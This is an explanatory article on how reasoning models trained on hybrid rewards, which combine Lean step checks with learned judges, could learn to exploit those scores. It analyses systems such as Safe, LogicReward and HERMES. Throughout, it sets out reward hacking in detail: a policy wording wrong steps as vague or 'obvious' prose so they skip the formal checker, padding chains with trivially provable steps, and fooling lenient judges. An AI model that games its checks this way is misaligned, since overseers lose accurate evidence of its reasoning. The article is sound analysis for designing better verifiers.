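# How reasoning models can exploit scores that combine formal step checks with learned judges

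## Reasoning steps, formal checks and learned judges

Large language models usually solve hard problems by writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. People and other programs can read the chain to check whether the argument is sound, and a training procedure can score it and reward the model for chains that score well. Some systems score a chain by translating each piece into a formal statement, which a machine then tries to prove. Where translation fails, a second model reads the piece and rates it. A reward that combines both checks is a hybrid score. The formal check is stricter than the second model, so a doubtful claim can score higher with the second model, and training may teach a model to exploit the difference. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a hybrid score while tracking how often its steps went through the formal check, so the evidence comes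 from related experiments and from reasoning about the incentives.

The policy is the model being trained, which writes the chain. A step is a unit of the chain that is scored separately. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a piece of natural language that asserts some conclusion on the basis of some assumptions. Designers choose where each step begins and ends. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that score every token (a word or word fragment) and others that merge neighbouring steps before scoring them.

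The running example is a small problem. A shop cuts a price P by 20% and then raises the reduced price by 20%. Is the price back at P? A correct chain needs two steps. The cut leaves 0.8P, and the rise brings that to 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P. So the answer is no, because the final price is 4% below P.

### Why steps get scores of their own

The reward that takes the least computation depends only on the final answer, and it works well. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for correct formatting, and placed no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

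But a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. For example, a chain for the price problem might read "a price that has fallen never fully recovers, so no". The answer is right, so a reward for final answers gives the chain full marks even though its reason is false.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often solutions to difficult problems contain a false step despite a correct answer. They collected 237 numbered solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, then labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. That figure overstates how often the whole argument failed, because the labels mark the earliest false claim whether or not the answer depended on it. The labelling was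 also hard, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which models must reason from a supplied text, 49.5% of chains with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. In some of them, the model used memorized knowledge that happened to agree with the answer key. In others, a later step corrected the error, but the unfaithful step remained in the chain. Both studies examined chains that models had already written, and neither trained a policy.

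Scoring steps is also practical because many tasks have no answer key. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point to open-ended questions and long agent tasks, where several outcomes may be acceptable. Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon's team closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

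### From a score to a training signal

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N selection, which involves no training. The model writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In an experiment by Lightman and colleagues, cited in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem in the MATH benchmark. Selecting by step scores found a correct final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when a model scored each solution as a whole.

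Training uses the score to change the model itself. A common method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of chains, 64 in that work and 16 in DeepSeek-R1. Each chain i receives a reward r_i, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of tokens in chains with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in chains with a negative advantage. Suppose four chains score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO makes chains like the first one more likely in the future, whereas best-of-4 would return the first chain without changing the model.

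Now shrink the gaps, so that the four scores are 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58. The advantages come out exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When little else separates the chains in a group, a slight edge in score pushes as hard as a large one. (GRPO also caps the size of each update and penalizes drift away from a reference model, which limits how far the policy moves in one go.)

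A system can combine step scores into one reward per chain and then apply the formula above, or it can keep them separate, as *DeepSeekMath* also did. That paper normalized all the step scores in a group, then gave each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later step.

During training, the policy learns whatever raises the score, which can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the task being done better. Best-of-N can also suffer from this, since the top sample may be the one the scorer overrates most, but it can only select from what the model already writes. Training can make overrated answers common. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found them prone to hacking in large-scale runs. Researchers still disagree about whether step scores from a learned model help in reinforcement learning.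 The survey by Liu and colleagues lists training runs where they did, as well as the PAPO experiments, in which GRPO on step scores alone ended in reward hacking and a collapse of training.

### What a formal checker guarantees

One answer to reward hacking is a scorer that is very hard to fool, such as a formal checker, a program that accepts a formal statement only if there is a proof of it. Proof assistants such as Lean are formal checkers, and so are SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

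A step written in English has to be translated into a formal language before a checker can check it. This translation is called autoformalization, and a language model usually does it. In an example from Cornish and colleagues, the claim that if one real number exceeds a second, and the second exceeds a third, then the first exceeds the third becomes a Lean theorem with three real variables, two premises and one conclusion. A separate program, the prover, then searches for a proof, and Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, verifies any proof it finds. A bad prover may therefore fail to prove a true statement, but it cannot get a false one accepted. To show that a statement is false, the prover has to prove its negation, for instance by finding numbers that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion.

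In the price example, the correct second step becomes "for every real number P, 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P", which Lean can prove by simple arithmetic.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, not whether that statement means what the prose meant, a property that Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) call faithfulness in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. Ordinary language makes faithfulness hard to achieve. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that people use "positive" to mean greater than zero in one context and zero or more in another. Mathematical prose also leaves things out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A faithful Lean version has to add that the set is not empty. Without that premise, the formal statement is false, since an empty set has no point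 at which the function could attain a maximum, and a good sentence fails the check.

Errors in the opposite direction matter more for a reward. Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for a translation that turns a wrong step into a true formal statement. In one case, a step assumed that 3^x = 5 and reached a conclusion containing 51, where the valid version had 45. The translator, a model called Kimina, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step had a valid proof, because any conclusion follows from an impossible premise.

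To measure how often translators silently correct errors, the researchers took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free and had a language model alter each one to make it invalid. They then ran both versions through eight translators and a prover. All four models fine-tuned for autoformalization had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, had the highest rate on the three harder of the four datasets. The researchers think this is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected steps much less often. The test covered only the translation of single steps, and no policy was being trained, so the steps were not optimized to score well. The results still show that a Lean proof of a translated step is weaker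 evidence for the original English step than it may seem.

### What a learned judge adds

Some steps never reach the checker. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose system *Safe* combines Lean checks with a learned judge, mention steps that only summarize and steps in geometry or combinatorics that are hard to express in Lean. A choice of strategy, such as "it is easier to work backwards from the final price", doesn't reach the checker either, because it is not a theorem.

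A learned judge is a trained model that rates a step from its text, so it can score any of these. One kind is the process reward model (PRM), which developers train to score the individual steps of a solution. It takes the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and returns a number, often between 0 and 1. The other common kind is a general language model prompted to assess the reasoning, perhaps after writing a short critique.

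A PRM learns from labelled steps. Human experts can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. Math-Shepherd, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, automates the labelling. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If two of eight reach it, the label is 0.25. The label measures how likely a step is to lead to the known answer, and a false step can still lead there. The false claim above, that a price never fully recovers, would lead nearly every continuation to the correct answer, "no", and so get a label close to 1.

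Prompted judges also have weaknesses. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the 237 physics solutions. Without a reference answer, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and on clean solutions) was 0.637, where chance gives 0.5. When the judges were given the correct answer, this rose to 0.796, but they got no better at spotting false steps in solutions whose answer was right. When the researchers told the judges that the answers in wrong solutions were certified correct, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Much of what looked like checking the argument was therefore checking the final answer. These were verdicts on whole solutions to very hard questions, and a judge will do better on problems about shop prices, but the results show that a judge can give a fluent verdict without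 verifying the reasoning.

A learned judge works only from the text, so wording affects its verdict too. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports a test in which replacing some words in complete answers with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to about 66%. A formal checker works on a translation of the prose, so phrasing can affect its verdict only by changing that translation.

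### One wrong step, worded two ways

When a chain in the shop example gets the second step wrong, the policy can write the mistake as the equation 1.2 × 0.8P = P. This is easy to translate into a formal statement that the equation holds for every price P. The statement is false, since a price of 100 becomes 96, so the checker rejects the step.

The policy can also write the same mistake in words, as "equal percentages balance out". A careful translator might recover the equation, and the checker would then reject this version too. A less careful one might produce 0.2P − 0.2P = 0, which is true and provable but irrelevant, because the second 20% applies to a smaller price. If the translator finds nothing definite enough to formalize, a hybrid score leaves the step to the judge.

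The example is deliberately simple, and a good judge would catch this mistake in either wording, so writing the step in prose would not raise its score. Prose is more likely to help on steps where the judge is unsure or wrong, but those are harder to fit into a sentence. If vaguely worded steps score a little above the group average, GRPO makes vague wording more common, much as it would a useful algebraic trick, even if the policy has no plan to deceive.

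A model could raise a hybrid score in two ways without improving its reasoning. It could avoid the formal check by wording doubtful steps so that they go to the judge. It could also pad the solution with steps that are sure to pass but do nothing to solve the problem, such as "0.8P = 0.8P". How much padding raises the score depends on how the system combines step scores.

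## How a step is sent to the formal checker or to the judge

A policy can steer a step away from the formal checker only if the step's wording affects where the step is sent. Liu and colleagues published the prompt that sorts steps in Safe, their 2025 system, and it shows how wording can have this effect. Safe scores five finished reasoning chains and keeps the best one. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, though they propose doing so and name the computation required as an obstacle.

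### Safe, step by step

Safe first uses a language model to split a reasoning chain into steps. The model must not change any words, even where the solution is wrong. If the program cannot parse the model's output, Safe splits the chain at periods and line breaks instead, which can wrongly split a number at its decimal point.

GPT-4o then receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step to check. It either writes a Lean theorem whose proof would support the step, or answers "False", meaning the step needs no check. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step concludes that the original price was $36. GPT-4o's theorem states that if the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36. GPT-4o has up to three tries at writing a theorem that Lean can read, and a prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then has up to 16 tries at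 proving it.

Every step ends up in one of four states:

- no verification required
- failed formalization
- proved
- formalized but not proved

Safe does not try to prove the negation of a statement, so the last state includes both false steps and true steps that GPT-4o mistranslated or the prover failed to prove.

A very small LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, turns the states into a score between 0 and 1. Its input is a string of symbols such as "proved, proved, no verification required", without the text of the steps. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 chains, using the correctness of the final answer as the label. The LSTM learned how much a skipped step should count from how often chains with similar patterns ended in a right answer, so nobody had to set that value by hand.

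A PRM separately reads the full text of the chain and scores it. Safe multiplies this score by the LSTM's, with a tunable weight. If both count equally, a chain with 0.9 from the PRM and 0.3 from the LSTM gets 0.27, while a chain with 0.6 from each gets 0.36. The researchers chose multiplication because a bad score from either model is hard to offset. In their tests, it also did better than a weighted sum, the maximum or the minimum.

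In Safe, the PRM scores every step, and the routing determines only whether Lean also checks it. When GPT-4o exempts a step from the Lean check, the LSTM still receives a symbol for that step, but only the PRM evaluates what the step claims.

### What Lean added to the score

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when each method picks one of five chains. The PRM column shows the score of the better of the two PRMs tested, and the last column shows how often at least one of the five chains had the correct final answer.

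| Model that wrote the chains | Single chain | PRM alone | LSTM alone | Safe | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |

The LSTM does nearly as well as the PRM, even though its input includes none of the solution's text. But Safe beats the PRM by only 0.6 to 2.7 points, and some of that gain would come from adding any second scorer. When the researchers paired the PRM with a model that rates whole solutions, the best pair came within 0.4 to 2.3 points of Safe. Safe also needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM.

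Liu and colleagues also counted how many steps fell into each state in Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 training problems. Of 43,652 steps, GPT-4o turned 30,809 into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of those, so Lean confirmed about 57% of all steps. Of the rest, 12,843 had no valid statement and 5,792 had a statement but no proof. (The paper gives the formalized share as 72.2%, but its counts give 70.6%.)

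Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to chains with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. The gap is modest, but the comparison judges each step by its chain's final answer, so a sound step that Lean proved counts against Lean if the chain goes wrong later. Still, a reward that treated every missing proof as an error would probably punish a lot of good reasoning, since two in five unproved steps came from chains that reached the right answer.

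Some of the noise comes from translating steps into Lean. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the Lean statements as poor translations of the original steps. The true share could well be higher, because models tend to overrate such translations. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) reports that a leading translation model with a published accuracy of 97% scored 67% when a Lean expert checked its output.

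### Where the wording decides

The prompt lets GPT-4o skip a "simple and intuitive" step if the model is confident that the step needs no verification, but requires it to verify all numerical operations, however simple they look.

These rules treat the two versions of the shop-price mistake differently. The equation 1.2 × 0.8P = P is a numerical operation, so GPT-4o has to translate it, and the prover will find no proof. "Equal percentages balance out" makes the same mistake without writing out an operation, so GPT-4o will skip the theorem if it classifies the claim as intuitive, as many people would. The rule is most dangerous for false claims that sound obvious, because a translator that reproduces the misconception will not write theorems for them.

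GPT-4o therefore acts as a learned judge before any formal checking begins. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) treats a failed formalization in Safe as an abstention by the checker. That is a fair description of Lean's role, but the abstention still affects the score because the LSTM has learned a value for it. The LSTM learned that value from chains generated without any reward for avoiding Lean.

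A step sent to Lean can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a chain misreads "60% off" in the shirt problem as meaning that the customer pays 60% of the original price, and concludes that the shirt used to cost $24, since 0.6 × 24 = 14.40. The prompt allows GPT-4o to take premises from the problem or from earlier steps. If GPT-4o takes the premise from the problem, it uses 0.4 and the theorem is false. If it copies the chain's misreading, it uses 0.6 and Lean proves a true theorem about the wrong problem. Lean never checks premises, so a misreading of the problem can go undetected even though the arithmetic is checked.

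### Four ways to combine the checks

Multiplying two scores is one of several ways to combine formal checks with a learned judge. These designs differ in what determines whether a step goes to the checker or the judge, which matters once a policy is trained on the resulting score.

The simplest design uses Lean's result when there is one and the judge for everything else. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a version for final answers, again selecting among answers without training the model. A model solves a problem many times, and the system tries to prove each distinct answer in Lean. It accepts a proved answer only if the proofs cover enough of the samples. Otherwise, it abstains or uses a fallback such as a majority vote or a learned verifier.

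One of its tests is the margin between the most common proved answer and the most common unproved rival. Suppose 6 of 32 solutions end in an answer that Lean has proved and 20 end in another that Lean could not settle. The margin is 6/32 − 20/32, or about −0.44, so the system should not trust the proof. The proved answer was correct 96% of the time when proofs covered most of the solutions, but only 20% of the time when they covered few. The unproved rival is often right because a missing proof may mean that the translator produced bad Lean or that the prover ran out of time.

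With a fallback, the translator determines whether a step goes to the formal checker or to the judge, and the reasoning model can influence the translator through its wording. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model has even more control, because it calls Lean itself while working on the problem. It is instructed to submit every critical step, but it has to decide which steps are critical.

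HERMES handles each submitted step more carefully than Safe does. After a translator writes the Lean statement, a language model translates it back into English and compares the result with the original step, which can catch silent corrections. The Kimina theorem about 3^x = 5, for instance, should come back as a claim about natural numbers, which a careful comparison would flag. A prover then works on the statement and its negation at the same time, so HERMES can distinguish a false step from one it failed to prove. HERMES also stores proved steps and supplies the most relevant ones as premises for later translations.

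If the translation fails, or the prover can neither prove nor disprove the step, the reasoning model is told that verification failed. It can then try another approach, or continue cautiously and check the step itself, so the same model writes and judges the step. That is reasonable when Lean's result is only advice. HERMES raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the 2025 AIME from 46.7% to 66.7% (14 to 20 of 30 questions) without any training. But if Lean's result were used as a reward, a policy could improve its score by never marking a doubtful step as critical.

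**The judge as a second chance.** Here every step or answer goes to the checker first, and the judge reviews the ones that fail. In some answer checkers used in training, a rule-based program compares final answers and a model reconsiders the ones the program rejects. The model being scored cannot avoid the strict check, but the judge makes the final decision on everything that fails it.

A judge can also review failures without being able to overrule the checker, as in *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026). This pipeline handles whole problems and involves no training. One model solves the problem, another states the problem and proposed answer in Lean, and a third writes the proof. If Lean rejects the proof, a judge reads the full attempt and labels the failure as mathematics or syntax. After a syntax failure, the prover tries the same statement again. After a mathematics failure,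 the problem goes back to the solver, as when the solver had derived π^7 instead of the correct π^6.

On the 2026 AIME, the judge received at least one failed proof on 58% of problems with one prover and on 83% with another. A wrong label from the judge mostly wastes computing time in Magenta, because the run succeeds only when Lean accepts a proof. If a reward let the judge overrule Lean, the same wrong label would give the policy credit for a false step.

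Safe multiplies the two scores, so the policy cannot avoid the PRM, and a poor PRM score lowers the whole chain's score. The policy can influence the string of symbols that the LSTM receives, since GPT-4o selects which steps get a theorem based on their wording. HERO, a training method that also combines a strict checker with a learned score, uses the checker's result to set the range in which the learned score can move.

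The policy can also write the formal statements itself, as it does in the training method PRoSFI. There is then no separate translator to misread a step or quietly repair it. But the policy fully controls which claims get a formal statement, and it could put an easy theorem next to a doubtful sentence. Something still has to check that the theorem matches the sentence.

Magenta had a version of this gap even though a separate model writes its statements. Using a solver with only 7 billion parameters, it produced checked proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the written explanations did not always match what the formal proofs established. The researchers therefore added another judge to compare the two.

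### How much translators can handle in 2026

Safe's counts reflect GPT-4o and a prover from 2024, and formalization has improved a great deal since then. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AxiomMath's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on advanced algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean that passed the checker. We can no longer safely assume that a step goes without a formal check because its mathematics is too advanced.

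Formal checks still don't cover every proof, even those from frontier models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many, but not all, of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain problems.

A training run also has far less computing power available for each claim. Safe made about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts per step on average. If a policy writes 16 chains of ten steps for each question, checking them at that rate takes roughly 1,280 model calls per question. Designers will be tempted to use small translators and few attempts, and the figures for those are much lower.

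Bourigault and colleagues found that the choice of translator made a large difference on MATH-500. Lean proved an answer for only 28% of problems with a general 7-billion-parameter translator, but for 79% with a translator built to work with a prover. Leang and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get a statement that both Lean and a judge accepted. On the 2026 AIME, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on its first call for about 66% of problems, and Goedel, a specialized translator, did so for 42%. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on every problem within six calls, while Goedel took about 120.

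Those results concern whole problems with their answers. Single steps are usually easier to translate. The best current evidence on them comes from Cornish and colleagues, who tested only steps they had already selected as checkable. Of the four specialized models, only Goedel produced valid Lean for more than 90% of steps on the three harder datasets. The general-purpose frontier models mostly failed less often. Safe left 29% of steps without a statement, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Cornish and colleagues' results because it includes steps that GPT-4o skipped.

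Translating a step into valid Lean is easier than translating it faithfully. Bourigault and colleagues read the proofs that the 7-billion-parameter translator had made possible and judged only about 43% faithful to the problem. The others proved something true but irrelevant, or a triviality of the form X = X. The test by Cornish and colleagues would miss some of these cases, because it can detect when a correct step becomes a false statement or a wrong step becomes a true one, but not when a correct step becomes a different true statement.

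The researchers repeated the test with errors inserted by simple text rules, such as a changed number or a swapped operator. On the three harder datasets, Goedel turned these steps into provable statements 9 to 11 percentage points more often than steps with subtler errors from a language model. The researchers think crude errors are easier for the translator to detect and correct. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the rules sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". If the researchers' explanation is right, though, a step with an obvious error could be more likely to be proved than one with a subtle error.

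Using a second model to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem helps a great deal. In an experiment on the 2026 AIME with Goedel as the translator, Magenta returned 19 verified answers out of 30 when a judge screened the statements, and all 19 were correct. Without the judge it returned 11, of which 5 were wrong. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Lean does not remove the need for learned judges, because the guarantee still depends on a judge's opinion of the translation.

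Better components do not always improve the final score, either. Ospanov and colleagues reran Safe with Goedel's translator and prover in place of the originals, using three models and four benchmarks. Accuracy changed by less than one point in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, it rose by 6.6 points on the AIME, or two questions. Picking one of five chains leaves limited room for improvement, so a better translator could still make a difference in training.

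### Steps that still escape

Some steps have no truth value for a checker to test. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of their 15,082 original steps, about 15%, because they only introduced notation or assigned values, as in "let x = 5". A stronger prover will not help with these steps, just as it will not help with summaries or choices of strategy. Most of them are harmless, but a definition can introduce a mistake, for example by setting x equal to the wrong quantity from the problem. Later steps will then rely on that definition as a premise.

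Formal checkers also can't verify claims about the world, but for a different reason. Yin argues that no formal system exists in which a proof could settle questions of medical diagnosis or fact-checking. Lean can check what follows from a patient's temperature reading, but not whether the reading is accurate.

Geometry made up only 873 of the 30,809 formal statements in Safe's data and had the lowest proof rate, at 72.3%. Combinatorics had 9,414 statements and a proof rate of 81.4%, which is higher than the researchers' warnings about Lean might suggest. GPT-4o-mini assigned these categories, so the boundaries between them are rough.

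Finally, a chain can go wrong by leaving something out. Yin points out that checking each proposed solution does not show that the list is complete. If the task is to find all real solutions of x² = 9, a chain might stop after stating that 3 is a solution, which is easy to prove. The missing solution, −3, is not in any step, so a step checker has no statement to reject. A judge that reads the whole chain might notice the omission.

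## Why wording a step to avoid the formal check raises its reward

Suppose a hybrid score gives a step 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails, whether it goes to the formal checker or the learned judge. The step's average reward is then its chance of passing. The checker passes a share a of correct steps and a share e of wrong ones, while the judge passes b of the correct steps and d of the wrong ones. The route premium is the extra reward a step earns on average by going to the judge instead of the checker, which is b − a for a correct step and d − e for a wrong one.

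The rates in this table are assumed, for illustration only.

| | Checker | Judge | Route premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | a = 0.80 | b = 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Wrong step | e = 0 | d = 0.35 | 0.35 |

The assumed checker is close to real ones. In Safe, the prover proved 81% of the formal statements. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that compare final answers with a key. Over 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but the programs failed to accept up to 22% of correct answers. Setting e to 0 overstates the checker's accuracy, because silent corrections let some wrong steps through. If e were 0.10, the premium for a wrong step would fall to 0.25.

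Wrong steps gain the most reward from being scored by the judge instead of the checker, but correct steps gain too. The assumed checker rejects a fifth of correct steps, so even a policy that never made a mistake would get more reward by writing in prose. A judge that was harsher than the checker on correct steps would reverse this. The extra reward for wrong steps is harder to remove, because if e is close to 0, almost any judge that sometimes passes a wrong step rewards wrong steps more on average than the checker does.

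A policy that gets 70% of its steps right receives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 if every step goes to the checker, and 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.77 if every step goes to the judge. The reward rises by more than a third although the policy reasons no better, and about 14% of the steps that pass are now wrong.

### Why mixing the checks can be worse than using either one

A correct step earns 0.80 more than a wrong one if the checker scores both, and 0.60 more if the judge scores both. But it earns only 0.45 more if the checker scores the correct step and the judge scores the wrong one.

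Selection error, a measure used in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), captures this problem. It is the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. At the assumed rates, selection error is 0.10 when both steps go to the checker, 0.20 when both go to the judge, and 0.275 when the correct step goes to the checker and the wrong one to the judge. Training may well push towards this last combination at first, because wrong steps gain more than twice as much as correct ones by switching from the checker to the judge.

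The researchers trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. They rewarded the explanations using deliberately flawed verifiers and tracked the true score. For the same selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A second implementation found a difference in the same direction, but its size remained very uncertain. The researchers argue that a lenient verifier gives the policy a bad behaviour to move towards, while a strict one mostly wastes training signal.

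A lenient judge is not always harmful, though. In one run, the verifier included a language model and ranked explanations well, with a selection error of 0.09. The resulting policy performed about as well as those trained on the exact reward. Each run used a single verifier for everything, so the experiment did not test routing, but it suggests that a judge's leniency matters less than whether it scores wrong steps above correct ones.

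### A published score with a route premium

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025), which scores answers to logic and language questions, also gives a step that would fail the formal check a higher logic score if it avoids the check. A language model translates each step for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The step's logic score is 1 if Isabelle proves it and 0 if Isabelle can read the translation but cannot prove it. If the translation has invalid syntax, the score is the average probability that a language model assigns to the step's tokens.

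This fallback measures how predictable the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. It might give a familiar misconception 0.8 (an assumed figure). The same misconception gets 0 if Isabelle can read its translation but finds no proof, so a model can gain 0.8 by wording a wrong step so that its translation is unreadable.

Avoiding Isabelle can also raise the reward for a correct step. In 300 samples, Xu and colleagues found that Isabelle had rejected some valid-looking inferences because they relied on unstated assumptions. The researchers reduce the problem by having the model write out these assumptions and revise them when a proof fails.

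Several features of LogicReward limit the extra reward a model can get by avoiding the formal check. Each step must list its premise, implicit assumption and conclusion on separate lines, which leaves less room for vague prose. The logic score is half of a step's score, and the final answer counts for as much as all the steps together. In a five-step chain, raising one logic score by 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the total, while a correct answer adds 0.5. A chain with a correct answer can never score below one with a wrong answer, so the extra reward matters mainly between chains whose answers are both right or both wrong.

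Xu and colleagues used the score to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each question, then trained the model on those choices. The extra reward for avoiding the formal check could affect which answers were picked, but the model did not repeatedly generate new reasoning chains and learn from their scores. The researchers left that kind of training for future work because the formal checks are slow.

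*LogicTrack* (2026) removes this reward for avoiding the formal check. Its translator gets several attempts at a step, and if all fail, the step gets 0 for verification. A wrong step therefore gains nothing on that part of the score by being untranslatable, but a correct step that the translator cannot handle also gets 0. *LogicTrack* uses its score to guide a search for good chains and does not train the policy.

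### How GRPO finds the wording

Suppose a policy generates eight chains for the shop-price problem, and all eight make the same mistake. Four write it as 1.2 × 0.8P = P, which goes to the checker. The other four write "equal percentages balance out", which goes to the judge. If nothing else affects the reward, the expected rewards are 0 for the equation and 0.35 for the prose. With these values, the group mean and standard deviation are both 0.175, so the equation has an advantage of −1 and the prose has an advantage of +1. GRPO therefore makes the prose wording more common. The policy cannot learn the correct calculation from this group because none of the eight chains contains it.

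Real verdicts are noisier. If the judge passes each prose version independently with probability 0.35, it rejects all four in about 18% of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal. In every other group, the net update favours prose. For example, if one prose version passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven chains get −0.38 each. Three of those seven are also prose, so the four prose chains have a combined advantage of +1.51, and the four equation chains have −1.51. The update favours prose even if the policy has no representation of the checker or of the error in the step.

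Wording usually affects how likely a step is to be formally checked, but doesn't guarantee either outcome. Suppose the translator formalizes a step 90% of the time when it is written as an equation and 30% of the time when it is written in prose. Switching to prose then avoids the check in an extra 60% of cases. If avoiding the check adds 0.35 to the reward for a wrong step and 0.15 for a correct one, the expected gains are 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 and 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A translator that handles loose prose nearly as well as equations shrinks both gains, provided its translations are faithful.

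In an experiment on final answers, false rejections alone changed how models worded their responses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with a variant of GRPO and deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, including correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still improved at arithmetic, so in this case the change of wording only delayed learning.

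False acceptances can also become more common as training continues. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse an idealized form of training in which a fixed verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Their variable q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They prove that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

H stands for wrong responses that the verifier accepts, G for correct responses and N for rejected ones. Each s is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make that group more likely. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen if training rewards a confident tone that suits both sound and unsound arguments. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if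 the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 70% but 25% of those are wrong, only 52.5% of all responses are correct. The theory covers whole responses and leaves out false rejections, which in a hybrid score would add another incentive to avoid the checker.

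The judge's pass rate for wrong steps, d, could also rise above 0.35. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter policy, given enough training, found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. That study concerned whole responses to tasks without a checkable answer. If the same thing happened with steps and d rose to 0.60, the premium for a wrong step would also be 0.60. A correct step sent to the judge would then earn only 0.35 more than a wrong one.

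### What evasive wording looks like

A formal statement needs definite quantities and a scope, such as "for every price P". A sentence like "the two changes cancel" doesn't specify amounts, variables or quantifiers, so the translator has to supply them or produce no formal statement.

A sentence can also contain several inferences, as in "The rise undoes the cut, so the price is back where it started and the customer pays the original amount." The first claim is false, but the last one follows from the one before it. A translator that writes only one theorem might formalize just the last inference, that a customer pays P if the price is P. Lean would prove this, and the whole sentence would pass.

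If a prompt exempts intuitive steps from the formal check, as Safe's does, a step can avoid the check by being worded as obvious, such as "clearly, a 20% rise makes up for a 20% cut".

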